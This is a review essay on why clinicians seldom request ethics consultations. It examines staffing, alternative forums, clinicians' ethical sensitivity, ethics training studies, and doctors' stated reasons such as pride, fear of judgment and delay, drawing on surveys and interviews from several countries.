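Children's hospitals show part of the same pattern. *Demand and Supply* (2023) covers 104 of them and finds no significant link between the number of consultations and either the size of the hospital or the number of its consultants. Hospitals with more paid time for ethics work did tend to have more consultations. The rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings of the same hospitals agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.5, so differences in paid time account for about a quarter of the differences in rank. Academic children's hospitals had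 fewer consultations than the others, whereas the national survey found the opposite for general hospitals.

Changes since 2000 also suggest that paid time matters more than the number of people. The number of Americans who performed consultations fell from about 29,000 to 27,000 while the number of consultations nearly doubled. Over the same period, the share of hospitals where the survey respondent's main role included "ethics" or a similar word rose from 4% to 24%, which suggests that more of the people doing consultations have ethics as their job.

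However, demand could instead be what determines staffing. A hospital that gets a hundred requests a year has good reason to hire an ethicist and can't easily gather four people for each request, so busy services would naturally turn to single consultants. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the demand or the staffing came first. Large hospitals also take sicker patients, including transfers from smaller hospitals, and bed count reflects this only roughly.

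Respondents' views on funding fit the idea that demand drives staffing at least as well as the reverse. In hospitals with 500 beds or more, only 32% of respondents thought their service had enough financial support, compared with 71% in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds. If ethicists in large hospitals were seeking out cases to fill their time, they would probably feel less short of resources. This is weak evidence, since people who work full-time in a program may always want a bigger budget for it.

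Even if staffing does drive the number of requests, clinicians may still refer too few cases. If requests triple after a hospital hires an ethicist, the new cases may involve patients who badly needed help and couldn't get it, or they may be cases the teams would have settled just as well alone. Whether other hospitals should hire an ethicist depends on which is true, and the regression can't distinguish the two.

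Whether clinicians refer too seldom also depends on the quality of the service. In the typical hospital, seven people share three cases a year, with four working on each, so each person takes part in only one or two. Only 8% of the people who do this work have completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. In such a hospital, many patients might benefit from an experienced ethicist but few from the consultation on offer, so a doctor who doesn't call may be right that it would add little. Calling the low numbers underuse also assumes that consultation helps, which researchers have tested in trials that assign patients to it by rule.

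### Do rounds and conferences already do the work?

In *Why Are There So Few Ethics Consults in Children's Hospitals?*, Carter, Brockman and colleagues (2017) offer the more reassuring explanation that most ethical discussion in a hospital takes place outside formal consultations. They studied their own hospital, the 301-bed Children's Mercy in Kansas City. They interviewed the chair of the ethics committee, five ethics consultants and the leaders of clinical services, then read minutes and other records for 2014.

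The study found nine regular settings where staff discussed ethics. One was the ethics consultation service, which did 12 formal and 7 informal consultations that year. Others included a monthly nurses' ethics forum, monthly ethics discussions in pediatric intensive care, and case conferences on newborns. The palliative care team saw 238 new patients and discussed each at least once at its weekly meeting, where ethical questions came up regularly.

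One of their cases shows how a patient can get ethical advice without a consultation. An ultrasound at 24 weeks of pregnancy found several severe abnormalities in the fetus, including a hole in the diaphragm and a narrowed aorta. The fetal health center invited members of the ethics committee and the palliative care team to help the parents and doctors consider the options. The parents chose to continue the pregnancy and to have comfort care at birth. But the baby was less sick than expected, and she spent almost a year in intensive care. At a conference on newborns, staff agreed not to add further treatment and to take her off the ventilator if she got worse, which happened a few weeks later. Ethics consultants had attended discussions in three settings, but the hospital counted no ethics consultations for this child.

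On this view, formal consultation is for the few disagreements that other discussions fail to resolve. Carter and colleagues write that a hospital with a strong ethical climate should not need it very often. This would explain why doctors who request a consultation so often describe a conflict, but the same pattern could just as easily appear if quiet problems were never discussed anywhere.

Minutes showing that staff discussed ethics don't establish that each patient's question was answered. Only about half of the nine settings regularly dealt with current patients, and a lecture on organ allocation doesn't settle an urgent decision about a particular child. Most of the meetings were also for staff, whereas an ethics consultant normally speaks to the family. Staff who talk only to each other can reach an agreement that the parents would have rejected. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that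 their hospital may not be typical. It has its own bioethics center, where several of them work, while 62% of American general hospitals have no academic affiliation. A 60-bed rural hospital with one consultation a year is unlikely to have eight other places to discuss ethics.

Göbert and colleagues reject this explanation for German newborn units because staff there named barriers, such as a lack of time, hierarchy, and consultants who knew little about newborns. But they had asked staff directly whether there were any hurdles, and most people can think of one when asked. Some of the answers support Carter and colleagues. One respondent wrote that the hospital's committee didn't understand the special problems of newborns, so the unit had developed its own procedure with obstetricians and with neonatologists from a university hospital. Another wrote that the doctors and nurses who know the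 patient can always reach a decision at the team meeting. The two explanations are compatible, since the first respondent's unit developed its own procedure because of a barrier to consultation.

The German palliative care teams that used ethics consultation also handled most ethical issues themselves, with 83% of hospices and 72% of outpatient teams usually dealing with them in internal meetings. Teams with a trained ethics consultant among their members had more consultations, the opposite of what would be expected if expertise inside the team replaced consultation. Among hospices, 41% of those with a trained member had six or more consultations a year, compared with 29% of those without. Among outpatient teams, the figures were 34% and 23%. The trained member may run many of these consultations, so the difference may reflect how easily teams can get one. Teams that like ethics consultation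 may also be more willing to send someone for training.

Ethics forums can increase requests too. Carter and colleagues say that issues raised in the nurses' forum sometimes lead to an ethics consultation. American teaching hospitals, which probably hold more conferences than other hospitals, have the most consultations. This could be because their patients are sicker, but one would not expect it if conferences simply replaced consultations.

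### Data that would separate the explanations

If low referral numbers mostly reflect underuse, independent reviewers of unreferred cases should find decisions that a consultation would probably have changed, such as dialysis for a woman who had refused it in writing. If they mostly reflect staffing, requests should rise in the months after a hospital hires an ethicist, rather than before, and fall while the post is vacant. If other forums are handling these questions, requests should rise when a ward stops holding its ethics rounds, and the records of unreferred patients should show that someone raised the ethical question and settled it with the patient or family.

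The records needed to test how hiring an ethicist affects the number of consultations probably exist already. American services keep internal records of about 91% of their consultations, so researchers could compare each hospital's monthly count with the dates when ethicists started and left. A hospital with several wards could also assign an ethicist to them in random order, which would prevent it from choosing the busiest wards first.

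Such a study would show whether more ethics staff leads to more consultations, but not whether the extra consultations were worth having. To find out, researchers would have to extend the hospitalists' study. Observers would join rounds at hospitals with large, small and no ethics programs, record the ethical issues they noticed, and follow each one until it was settled or the patient left, noting who discussed it and whether the patient or surrogate had a say. Reviewers who did not know which hospital a case came from would then identify missed cases, in which no one requested a consultation but one would probably have changed the outcome. If hospitals with more ethics staff had fewer missed cases, the extra consultations would be reaching people who needed them. If missed cases were equally common everywhere, the extra consultations would mostly be going to patients who did not need them.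 Fewer missed cases on wards with regular ethics rounds, however many consultations they had, would support Carter and colleagues.

The study would be expensive, since more than a quarter of the patients on those rounds had an issue to follow. Reviewers would also disagree, because whether a patient would have been better off with a different decision is partly a question of values. If a family agreed to six more weeks on a ventilator after a careful talk with a good doctor, one reviewer might see a well-handled case and another a missed referral. Researchers could reduce this problem by at first counting only clear failures, such as treatment that contradicted a written refusal or a decision by someone with no authority to make it. That would give a minimum estimate of underuse, which no one has now.

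## Do clinicians notice when a case raises an ethical question?

Clinicians usually notice an ethical question when people openly disagree about a patient's care. Nobody has a good estimate of how often they notice one when everyone agrees, but several findings suggest that they often don't.

Ethical sensitivity is the ability to notice that a situation raises an ethical question. The American psychologist James Rest put it first among four things a person needs to act well. A doctor has to notice that a choice affects someone in a morally important way, judge which option is right, want to do the right thing more than she wants to finish on time or avoid a quarrel, and then do it. She can fail at any one of these even if she is capable of the others. For example, a surgeon who reasons well about consent and has the courage to postpone an operation may still go ahead because she doesn't notice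 that the patient has not understood it.

Rest's first component, moral sensitivity, covers the first two steps to a referral, noticing something and seeing it as an ethical question. His other three components don't match the later steps, because a doctor can judge and act rightly without outside help. Ineichen, Christen and Tanner (2017), in *Measuring value sensitivity in medicine*, add that a sensitive person also gives the issue some importance. They cite research in which people who lacked this ability unknowingly acted against their own values despite the best of intentions.

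### Why clinicians' own reports are not enough

Clinicians cannot report ethical questions they did not notice. Suppose one doctor meets 20 ethical questions a year and notices 18, while another meets 60 and notices 20. In a survey, the second doctor will report more questions and seem more sensitive to them, even though she missed two-thirds of hers. A doctor who tells researchers he never felt he needed help may handle dilemmas well or may not notice them.

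Researchers sometimes treat the number of ethical challenges clinicians report as a measure of their ethical sensitivity. In *Ethical challenges in the neonatal intensive care units*, an Iranian survey, physicians reported more ethical challenges than nurses did, which the researchers suggest may indicate higher ethical sensitivity. Physicians may also report more because they make more of the decisions that raise these challenges.

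Interviews have a related problem, because the interviewer has already told the clinician what to look for. Torjuul, Nordam and Sørlie (2005), in *Action ethical dilemmas in surgery*, asked ten surgeons at a Norwegian university hospital to describe ethically difficult situations from their work. The surgeons said they faced ethical dilemmas almost daily or weekly. This shows that they could recognize such situations when asked, but not what they would have noticed unprompted during ordinary work.

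### Observers on morning rounds

In *Frequency of Ethical Issues on a Hospitalist Teaching Service* (McCarthy, Real de Asua and colleagues, 2019), two hospitalists who belonged to the ethics committee joined morning rounds at an 862-bed New York hospital and found ethical issues in 77 of 270 patients. They also recorded whether anyone on the treating team had noted an issue. In 65 of the 77 cases, someone had, while only the two hospitalists identified an issue in the other 12 (16%).

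All five patients who had a formal ethics consultation were among the 77. If the team had noted the issue in all five, it had also noted it in 60 of the other 72, or about five in six of the unreferred cases. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that clinicians may fail to call because they don't recognize a problematic situation, but in their own data this could explain only a small share of the unreferred cases.

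But the 84% probably overstates how often the teams notice ethical issues. Before rounds began, the observers told each team that they were documenting ethical issues, which would make anyone look harder for them. Only 10 of the 28 eligible attending physicians took part, and they may have been the ones most comfortable with ethics. McCarthy and colleagues also don't explain what counted as noting an issue. A young doctor who says that a patient's daughter is unhappy with the plan may think of this as a family problem, not an ethical one.

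The observers would have missed many of the same problems as the team, because they listened to the discussion on rounds and could not easily find a problem that nobody mentioned. They also defined an ethical issue as a conflict of values or preferences among the people involved, which leaves out cases where everyone agrees. If they had observed the case of the woman whose team put her on dialysis against her forgotten written refusal, they would have heard a kidney specialist and her son agree on a reasonable plan. Nurses and families, who might have known more, were not asked for their views.

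The two observers agreed closely with each other. They initially agreed on 94% of the 270 patients and differed on 17. But two people who each flagged 29% of patients at random would agree on about 59% of them. A statistic called kappa corrects for this; it is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Here it was (0.94 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.85, which is high.

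High agreement shows that the two observers applied the checklist consistently, but the checklist could still be wrong. Both observers worked at the same hospital and used the same definitions. The hospital's own ethics division had developed the checklist as part of a study of ethics consultations at seven New York hospitals, *Clinical ethics and the quality initiative* (Nilson, Acres and colleagues, 2008). Most of those consultations involved conflict. Because the categories came from cases that had already been referred, they may suit unreferred cases less well.

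The result also depended on how serious a problem had to be for the observers to count it as a true ethical issue. After discussing the 17 patients they disagreed about, they dropped nine because the problem did not seem serious enough. If they had kept those nine, and the team had noted none of them, the team would have missed 21 of 86, or 24% instead of 16%.

### Spotting issues in written cases

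Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same written cases and counting the ethical issues they notice. Hébert, Meslin and Dunn (1992), in *Measuring the ethical sensitivity of medical students*, gave four short cases to University of Toronto medical students in all four years in 1990. The students listed the ethical issues in each case, and the researchers sorted the answers under autonomy (the patient's right to decide), beneficence (acting for the patient's good) and justice. Scores rose between the first and second year, then fell in later years. Scores did not vary with age or grades.

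In an earlier trial of such cases at Toronto, 281 students listed an average of 2.72 issues per case, about a third of the seven to nine that an expert panel had outlined. But the panel had discussed the cases at leisure, while the students answered during an examination. Counting also treats every issue as equal, so a student who wrote only that nobody had asked the patient what she wanted would score low, even though that might have been the one issue that mattered.

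This makes the fall in the later years hard to interpret. Clinical training may dull students' sensitivity, or it may teach them to list only the issues that would change what they do. The older students may also never have been as sensitive as the second-year class, since the researchers compared four different classes in one year.

Naudé and Bornman (2026), in *Moral intensity and ethical sensitivity in pre-service therapeutic sciences clinicians*, studied how much the case affects whether clinicians notice an ethical question. They analyzed answers from 120 final-year students of audiology, speech therapy, physiotherapy and occupational therapy in South Africa. For each of twelve cases, the students picked the relevant ethical principles from a list of ten and described the ethical concerns in their own words. Their choice of principles counted as correct if it included at least one that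 experts had chosen.

On average, about 73% of the students succeeded at each task, but success on one often didn't go with success on the other. In one case, 77% picked a suitable principle but only 36% described the problem adequately. In another, 29% picked a suitable principle and 96% described the problem well. If the test had used only the list of principles, most students would have appeared to miss the problem in the second case, though nearly all of them had recognized it.

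Two experts also rated each case for moral intensity, meaning roughly how serious, likely, immediate and close to home the harm is, and how widely people agree that it is wrong. Students described the problem better in more intense cases (correlation 0.81), but how well they picked principles was almost unrelated to intensity (−0.10). With only twelve cases, the stronger correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95. The scoring may also account for part of it, because students got credit for discussing the people affected and the circumstances, and a dramatic case offers more of both to write about.

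If the finding holds, clinicians are probably more likely to miss ethical questions in ordinary cases. The experts' ratings ran from 20 to 28 on a scale from 6 to 30, so the test included no truly dull cases, which are common in hospitals. Written cases are also easier than real ones because someone has already picked out the facts that matter and the students know they are looking for an ethical problem, while a nurse has to pick out those facts during a twelve-hour shift.

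Ineichen and colleagues tried to hide the purpose of their test. Participants read a hospital case on a screen and, after it disappeared, chose the statements they associated with it from a list. Each statement described a value without naming it, and some were strategic, concerning costs, performance or the hospital's reputation. Among 48 people, nurses chose and gave weight to more statements about principles such as autonomy and avoiding harm, while hospital managers favored the strategic ones. The sample is small, and the researchers had expected this difference and used it to check that the test worked. The result still suggests that people tend to notice the values central to their jobs, so asking how sensitive a person is to ethical questions may be too simple.

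Many studies use a simpler method, a questionnaire on which clinicians rate their own ethical sensitivity. In *Physical Therapists' Ethical and Moral Sensitivity*, 75 therapists averaged 116 out of 140 points, which the researchers call high. But clinicians who miss ethical questions don't know they miss them, so they have no reason to rate themselves low.

### Who decides what counts as an ethical question?

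All these methods except self-rating need someone to decide what the right answers are, and doctors and ethicists decide differently. Braunack-Mayer (1998), in *General Practitioners Doing Ethics*, interviewed 15 general practitioners in South Australia in 1994 and let them decide what counted as an ethical problem. They named 44 problems. The largest group, 10 of the 44, concerned relations with colleagues, typically when the doctor thought another doctor was treating a patient badly. Such disagreements rarely appear in the records of hospital ethics services.

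Braunack-Mayer then asked why these were ethical problems and got 24 explanations. Thirteen fitted the usual textbook definition, in which a person has to choose between conflicting values or courses of action. Five were about a threat to the doctor's own integrity or reputation, two were about the relationship with a patient, and four were that everybody knows abortion or euthanasia is an ethical issue.

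One of the doctors, whom she calls Dr Dunt, had supported a woman who wanted a home birth against the wishes of the local obstetrician. The woman needed a caesarean in hospital, and she and the baby did well. Dr Dunt said the biggest problem for him had been "to fear for myself", since he would have had no support if anything had gone wrong. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress write in the best-known textbook of medical ethics that self-interest can make a choice hard without making it a hard moral choice. An ethicist who followed the textbook might still have flagged this case, but for a different reason, such as the woman's right to decide where to give birth.

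Bauer (2001), in *Defining Ethical Problems in Medicine*, a short discussion of Braunack-Mayer's findings, asks whether it is a problem if physicians and bioethicists classify different things as ethical. It may not be a problem for patients, as long as somebody deals with what is wrong. But it makes missed questions hard to measure, because a question counts as "missed" only when the reviewer listed it and the team did not. Researchers could reduce this problem by having an ethicist, a nurse and a relative each make a list, and counting a question as missed only if at least two of them listed it.

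### How ethical questions disappear from view

Clinicians can stop noticing an ethical question when a decision becomes routine. Suppose a man of 85 with dementia keeps pulling out his feeding tube, and a doctor orders soft mitts that stop him from using his fingers. On the first evening, the nurse and the doctor discuss whether this is right. After that, whoever is on duty each morning renews the order along with the blood tests. By the twelfth day, nobody has asked again whether the tube is worth losing the use of his hands. If someone had proposed two weeks in mitts at the start, the staff would probably have discussed it.

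There is some indirect evidence for this effect. A talk by ethicists at Benjamin Krohmal's hospital led to more consultation requests about restraints, which staff had presumably been using all along. The talk probably made them see a familiar practice as an ethical question, though it may just have told them whom to call. The Norwegian surgeons said that overtreatment happens because it is easier to act than to refrain. One of the Australian general practitioners began his interview by saying that he couldn't think of anything to talk about, and then settled on abortion, though his working day must have contained plenty of ethical questions. Braunack-Mayer cites writers on general practice who complain that such "neon" issues have drawn attention away from the mundane ones.

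Routines can also be useful. A hospital may have a standard procedure for restraints because people once thought carefully about the ethics. Staff do not have time to reconsider every decision each morning. The risk is that a routine designed for a few days continues for weeks, or is used for a patient it was never meant for.

Recasting turns an ethical question into one that a specialist can answer. In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman with diabetes refuses amputation of an infected foot. The team asks a psychiatrist whether she is able to make this decision, and the psychiatrist reports that dementia prevents her from understanding what will happen without surgery. The team treats the matter as closed, and her daughter signs the consent form. But the psychiatrist assessed only her understanding. Somebody still has to decide how much her steady refusal should count, given that the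 operation might save her life but she will wake up without a foot and not know why. One of the Norwegian surgeons said that any operation feels like an intrusion to patients with dementia, since nobody can talk it through with them first.

Teams can treat a question as technical by ordering another scan, as legal by calling the hospital's lawyer, or as a communication problem by arranging another meeting with the family, and often they are right to. In Relias Media's *‘Mere Presence’ of Ethicist Can Encourage Nursing Participation*, Tim Lahey, who chaired the ethics committee at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center, describes a nurse who called because a delirious patient was getting more aggressive treatment than she had said she wanted when her mind was clearer. Lahey helped the nurse plan how to raise it with the doctor. The doctor had already talked with the patient and a loved one about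 her wishes but hadn't told the nurse, so there was nothing left to decide once the nurse found out.

That suggests a simple test, which is to ask whether anything would remain to be decided after the specialist answered. Nothing was left to decide for the nurse's patient, but the most important decision remained for the woman with the infected foot.

Clinicians can miss an ethical question when everyone involved agrees, because many people take conflict as the sign of an ethical problem. Braunack-Mayer describes a doctor, whom she calls Dr Williams, whose patient was pregnant by her husband, wanted an abortion, and asked the doctor to help conceal it from him. Dr Williams said that "it wasn't particularly an ethical problem" for her, because what she believed and what she wanted to do were the same. She found the concealment difficult, mainly because it distressed her patient, and she was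 struggling with her own infertility at the time. The patient may well have been entitled to secrecy, but whether a doctor should help deceive a husband is an ethical question even when doctor and patient agree on the answer, and the husband was not there to raise it.

Some definitions of ethical sensitivity also do not cover ethical questions that arise without conflict. According to *The psychometric properties of instruments measuring ethical sensitivity in nursing*, nursing researchers most often use the model of Lützén, who in 1993 defined moral sensitivity partly as the ability to recognize a moral conflict. A nurse could fully meet that part of the definition and still miss an ethical question on which her whole ward agreed.

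Ethical questions are easy to miss when they concern people other than the patient being treated. *A systematic review of educational interventions to enhance ethical sensitivity* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of nursing students whose teaching cases were only about the care of single patients. These students often failed to see the ethical side of distributing medical resources, and some thought an unfair distribution was not an ethical matter.

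### Does ethics training help?

Ethics courses can raise scores on sensitivity questionnaires, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians notice more in practice. Shi and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of ethics courses for nursing students, published between 2015 and 2024. Thirteen of the 16 courses that used active methods (role-play, simulated patients or case discussion) produced a significant gain, as did three of the five that relied mainly on lectures. They conclude that active methods work better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

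Only five of the studies assigned students at random, and three of those found a gain. One of them, *Problem-based learning versus reflective practice on nursing students’ moral sensitivity* (Zia, Sabeghi and Mahmoudirad, 2023), divided 74 Iranian students into three groups. Two groups worked through ethical dilemmas in four two-hour sessions, one by solving the problems together and the other by structured reflection. The third had only its normal classes. Both trained groups scored higher on moral sensitivity than the third immediately afterwards and three months later. Three months was the longest follow-up in the review, and 16 of the studies had none.

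All 21 studies measured sensitivity with questionnaires, so a higher score may mean that students notice more ethical problems, or that they have learned how an ethically sensitive nurse is supposed to answer. In one study, a month of ethics messages sent to students' phones raised scores significantly, as did a month of group discussion and role-play. Reading messages could easily teach students which answers sound right, but it seems unlikely to train them to notice an ethical problem on a busy ward.

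Results for working nurses are less encouraging. For *Effect of Ethics Seminar on Moral Sensitivity and Ethical Behavior* (2020), Choe, Kim and colleagues ran a two-hour monthly seminar for six months at a Korean hospital. The moral sensitivity scores of the 17 nurses who attended did not rise significantly, though with so few nurses the study could easily have missed a moderate gain. Ineichen and colleagues cite research in which medical students' sensitivity fell during their ethics teaching.

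A better trial would train the staff on randomly chosen wards and later send observers on rounds who didn't know which wards had been trained. The observers would need to read the records and talk to patients and relatives as well as listen to the doctors. In New York, the teams had already noted the issue in 65 of 77 patients, so perfect training could have added only 12 more. Any further benefit would have to come from routine and undisputed cases, which the New York observers did not count.

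## Why do doctors who see an ethical problem keep the decision to themselves?

Doctors who recognize an ethical problem usually try to settle it with the people already involved in the case. At the New York hospital where two observers joined morning rounds, the treating teams had noted an ethical issue in 65 patients, but only five patients on those rounds had a formal ethics consultation. Surveys and interviews suggest five main reasons: doctors see the decision as their responsibility, trust their own judgment, fear what an outsider might think of them, dislike the delay, or doubt the consultants' competence. Some of these reasons are much better justified in a small hospital than in a large one.

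### How doctors manage without a consultation

In telephone interviews, DuVal and colleagues asked 310 doctors to describe a recent ethical dilemma they had faced and the decisions that followed. Most of the doctors had looked for help, either from people involved with the patient or from others they trusted. They often seemed to put avoiding conflict ahead of their other goals.

Colleagues with the same training are quick to reach and often useful, but they may overlook the same options. One doctor learned from a colleague that a patient's partner had HIV, and could not tell the patient without breaching the partner's confidence. Other colleagues reassured the doctor by agreeing that he or she could do no more than counsel the patient. An ethicist might have asked whether the first colleague could press the partner to tell the patient, or whether the law allowed a warning.

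One doctor avoided conflict by repeatedly explaining a poor prognosis until the patient and family understood it and agreed to change the care. Others gave in to families or deceived them. When a family would not allow a do-not-resuscitate order, one doctor made only a token attempt at resuscitation and let them believe it was a full one. Another continued dialysis because the family's religion required it, although the patient was nearly brain dead and had a living will to the contrary.

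Both doctors knew they had an ethical problem, since these were the dilemmas they chose to describe. But conflict is the most common reason for requesting a consultation, and a doctor who gives in to a family ends the conflict. The patient's own wishes can then be overridden without anyone objecting.

These accounts are short and one-sided, and doctors probably recalled the cases that had made the strongest impression on them. The interviewers also didn't ask the doctors why they had not called an ethics consultant, so these explanations are inferences from their behavior.

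### What doctors say when asked directly

Two American surveys asked doctors what kept them from requesting an ethics consultation. One is the national survey of internists, in which 41% were hesitant to ask an ethics committee for help, according to American Medical News' *Willing, but waiting* (2008). The other is the 2019 survey of staff at an academic medical center in San Diego, *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*. About half of the physicians who replied had requested a consultation at some point, as had 45.5% of the advanced practice staff, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The table compares the reasons given in the two surveys, both of which let respondents give more than one.

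| Reason | Internists who hesitated, 1999–2000 | San Diego physicians who had never asked, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Never felt the need for help | Not reported | 41.1% |
| Did not know the service existed | Not reported | 32.9% |
| Hard to reach, or did not know how to | 3% | 16.4% |
| Too time-consuming, or slows or complicates decisions | 29% | 9.6% |
| Might make things worse | 15% | Counted in the row above |
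| Consultants unqualified | 11% | Not reported |
| Consultation unhelpful | 9% | 0% |
| Advice inconsistent with good practice | 9% | Not reported |
| Concerned about confidentiality | 3% | Not reported |
| Fear of reprisal | 1% | Not reported |
| Other | 22% | 65.8% |

The internists' percentages add up to 102, so they probably describe the hesitant doctors and not the whole sample. If so, about 12% of all the internists (29% of the 41% who hesitated) hesitated because of the time involved. The San Diego percentages describe only 73 physicians, and most of their colleagues did not answer the survey.

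A third of those 73 physicians had not heard of the ethics service, even though it answered calls day and night and handled about 115 consultations a year. Most of the staff who replied had worked there for more than five years. The physicians who had not heard of the service had not decided against using it, and a notice in the staff newsletter might have reached them. Under "other", some physicians wrote that they were not the attending physician on the case, or that they had gone to risk management, the hospital office that handles legal exposure.

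### "It is my responsibility"

For *Why doctors use or do not use ethics consultation* (2006), Orlowski, Hein and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 186 doctors at a hospital in Tampa, Florida, and 121 replied. They compared doctors who said they used, or would use, ethics consultation when a case called for it with doctors who said they did not and would not. Of the non-users, 72.2% agreed that resolving issues with the patient or family was their responsibility. Of the users, 90.8% believed in shared decision-making or in the importance of other points of view.

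These two percentages concern different beliefs, and a doctor could easily hold both, so they don't show that users feel less responsible for their patients. The non-users were also a small group. Among 121 doctors, these percentages are possible only if 18, 36 or 54 non-users answered, so a few different answers could have changed the result noticeably.

Being responsible for a patient gives a doctor good reason to stay involved in a decision, but little reason to avoid asking for advice. An attending who calls a cardiologist about a patient's heart remains responsible for the patient afterward. Responsibility would be a reason against ethics consultation only if the consultant took over the decision, or if outsiders understood too little about the patient to say anything useful.

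Orlowski and colleagues asked doctors whether ethics consultants "cannot grasp the full picture from the outside". Doctors who used ethics consultation somewhat disagreed, while those who didn't were neutral. The link was much stronger among surgeons, and surgeons who agreed with the statement were very likely not to use consultation. A link that strong would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0004), but the survey can't show whether the belief or the avoidance came first. A surgeon may avoid consultants because she thinks they miss too much, or she may have adopted that view to explain a habit she already had.

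In *The Unique Characteristics of Surgical Consults* (2021), Meredyth, whose team compared surgical and non-surgical ethics consultations in New York, said that surgeons had seemed to work through difficult decisions on their own. Some surgeons do know things an outsider doesn't. A surgeon who met the patient before the operation may remember how the patient weighed the risk of a long recovery, even if nobody wrote it down. But that is a reason to tell the consultant about those conversations. The consultant may also learn something the surgeon doesn't know, because patients sometimes tell a nurse or a chaplain things they would not say to the person about to operate on them.

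Doctors sometimes have a broader idea of who counts as an outsider. One of the doctors interviewed by telephone refused to make decisions "based on people extraneous to the actual decision making". Another described deliberately leaving the patient, the nurses and "other people" out of the process and letting the family's wishes prevail over the patient's. The research team suggested that some doctors may avoid conflict in a group by admitting only people who are likely to agree. If so, the doctor's sense that everyone involved had agreed would mean very little.

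### Confidence

Of the 73 San Diego physicians who had never requested a consultation, 30 said they had never felt the need for help, which was the most common answer. However, 12 of the physicians who replied to the survey had never met an ethical dilemma and presumably had no need for a consultation. If all 12 were among the 30, only 18 of the 73, or about a quarter, had met a dilemma and felt able to handle it alone.

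Some of this confidence is probably justified. An intensive care doctor who talks with dying patients' families every week may be better at it than a committee member who does so twice a year. But doctors get little feedback on ethical decisions. A doctor who misdiagnoses a heart rhythm often finds out because the treatment fails, while one who keeps an unconscious man on a ventilator for months seldom learns whether he would have wanted it. Twenty years of such decisions can therefore make a doctor more confident without improving the decisions.

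Navin, Wasserman and colleagues, in *When Do Pediatricians Call the Ethics Consultation Service?*, surveyed pediatricians at two suburban academic hospitals in the Midwest in 2017 and 2018. Pediatricians' most common reasons for not requesting a consultation were inconvenience and their own expertise in pediatric ethics. Less experienced pediatricians were more likely to use formal ethics consultation and to have had formal ethics training.

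Pediatricians with more formal training called more often, which weakens the harmless explanation that experienced pediatricians call less because they need less help. Similarly, German palliative care teams that included a trained ethics consultant had more consultations than other teams. Training may teach doctors what a consultation is for, or younger doctors may have always known ethics services as a normal part of a hospital. The survey can't separate the effects of training and age, because the younger doctors also tended to be the trained ones.

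Pride is also a reason, according to Douglas Diekema, a pediatric emergency physician and ethics consultant in Seattle. He told American Medical News that clinicians see bioethics, unlike cardiology, as something they all do. Calling an ethicist can feel like admitting to not knowing how to be a good doctor, whereas a pediatrician who calls a cardiologist admits only to not being a cardiologist. Orlowski and colleagues likewise found that doctors who did not use consultation tended to think they were already proficient in ethics.

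Doctors' ratings of their own proficiency are no more reliable than their ratings of their own sensitivity. A doctor could check their proficiency with little effort by occasionally asking for a second opinion on a case that seems easy. If the consultant usually raises nothing new, the doctor's confidence is probably justified.

### Fear of judgment

Ethicists cite fear of repercussions far more than doctors do. Arthur Caplan, then director of the bioethics center at the University of Pennsylvania, told American Medical News that physicians fear attracting the attention of hospital lawyers because too many ethics services work under the hospital's risk managers. David Fleming of the University of Missouri says in *Encourage Reluctant Clinicians to Contact Ethics* (2022) that staff typically call for a consultation during a conflict, when a doctor is most likely to worry about criticism and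 legal trouble. Yet only 1% of the hesitant internists cited fear of reprisal, and 3% cited concern about confidentiality. In the 310 accounts of dilemmas, doctors extremely rarely mentioned worrying about lawsuits.

Doctors may find it easier to complain to an interviewer about the time involved than to admit that they are afraid. Ethicists remember the colleagues who were hostile to them. In Relias Media's *Be on Your Best Behavior*, the ethicist Craig Klugman recalls that when he was a student following a hospital physician, the physician asked to borrow a stethoscope, and Klugman reminded him that ethics students don't carry one. The physician ignored him for the rest of the day and finally asked, "So, was I ethical?" Such stories don't show how many doctors feel this way.

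In 2021 Will Schupmann, a sociologist at UCLA, interviewed 31 clinical ethicists from across the United States about their authority in their hospitals. Relias Media's *Do Clinicians Follow Ethics Recommendations?* reports that, according to these ethicists, many clinicians saw ethics as a compliance office, and some told colleagues not to call it. One department chair had told clinicians never to call. Several ethicists tried to calm fears of the "ethics police", and one began consultations by assuring the team that physicians still made the final decisions about treatment.

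The fear has some basis. Schupmann writes that ethics consultants, as a profession, hope to support hospital staff but also to act as a "watchdog" that keeps medical decisions within ethical standards. Consultants record most of their consultations in the patient's chart, and they often recommend one best course of action. If the doctor then does something else, the chart contains a signed disagreement that a lawyer could later cite. Aliza Narva, who directs ethics at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, says in *Encourage Reluctant Clinicians to Contact Ethics* that some clinicians still expect ethics consultants to handle accusations such as conflicts of interest or impairment. She calls this view old-fashioned, because a hospital would now treat such accusations as personnel matters.

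Fear of judgment can explain why a doctor does not request an ethics consultation, but it doesn't make that choice right for the patient. The patient has more reason than usual to want an informed outsider's opinion when the doctor expects that outsider to object. The fear is more reasonable when the doctor expects an unfair judgment, for example from a consultant who has never worked on a ward and does not realize that stopping a drug suddenly would be dangerous.

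Protecting one's reputation can also backfire. In one of the telephone accounts, a patient on a ventilator told the team that he wanted to come off it, but he had said the opposite in front of his wife. The doctor asked him to repeat the request with her there so that nobody could question the decision later. She wept and said she would die without him, and he said he didn't want to come off. The doctor then said there would be no more questions because the patient couldn't make up his mind. An ethics consultant could have talked with the patient and his wife separately beforehand. This might not have changed the outcome, but he would not have had to choose between the ventilator and his wife's distress in front of the whole team.

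### Delay

The hesitant internists cited time more often than any other specific reason. *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams* reports that time is also a barrier in Germany, where 44% of the outpatient teams that answered the question and 30% of the hospices named the difficulty of arranging appointments with everyone involved. Outpatient teams treat people at home, so a meeting may have to bring together a family doctor, a visiting nurse and a relative who lives far away. Fleming describes the same problem in American hospitals when people expect "everyone" to attend a discussion of the goals of care.

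Only seven of the 73 San Diego physicians said that a consultation would slow or complicate decisions. One staff member who had used the service complained that the consultant sometimes took two or three days to write anything down. The published figures on timeliness can't show whether consultations were slow. For all three professions, they are identical to the figures on whether the team acted on the consultant's advice, but the p-values differ, so one set is probably a copying error.

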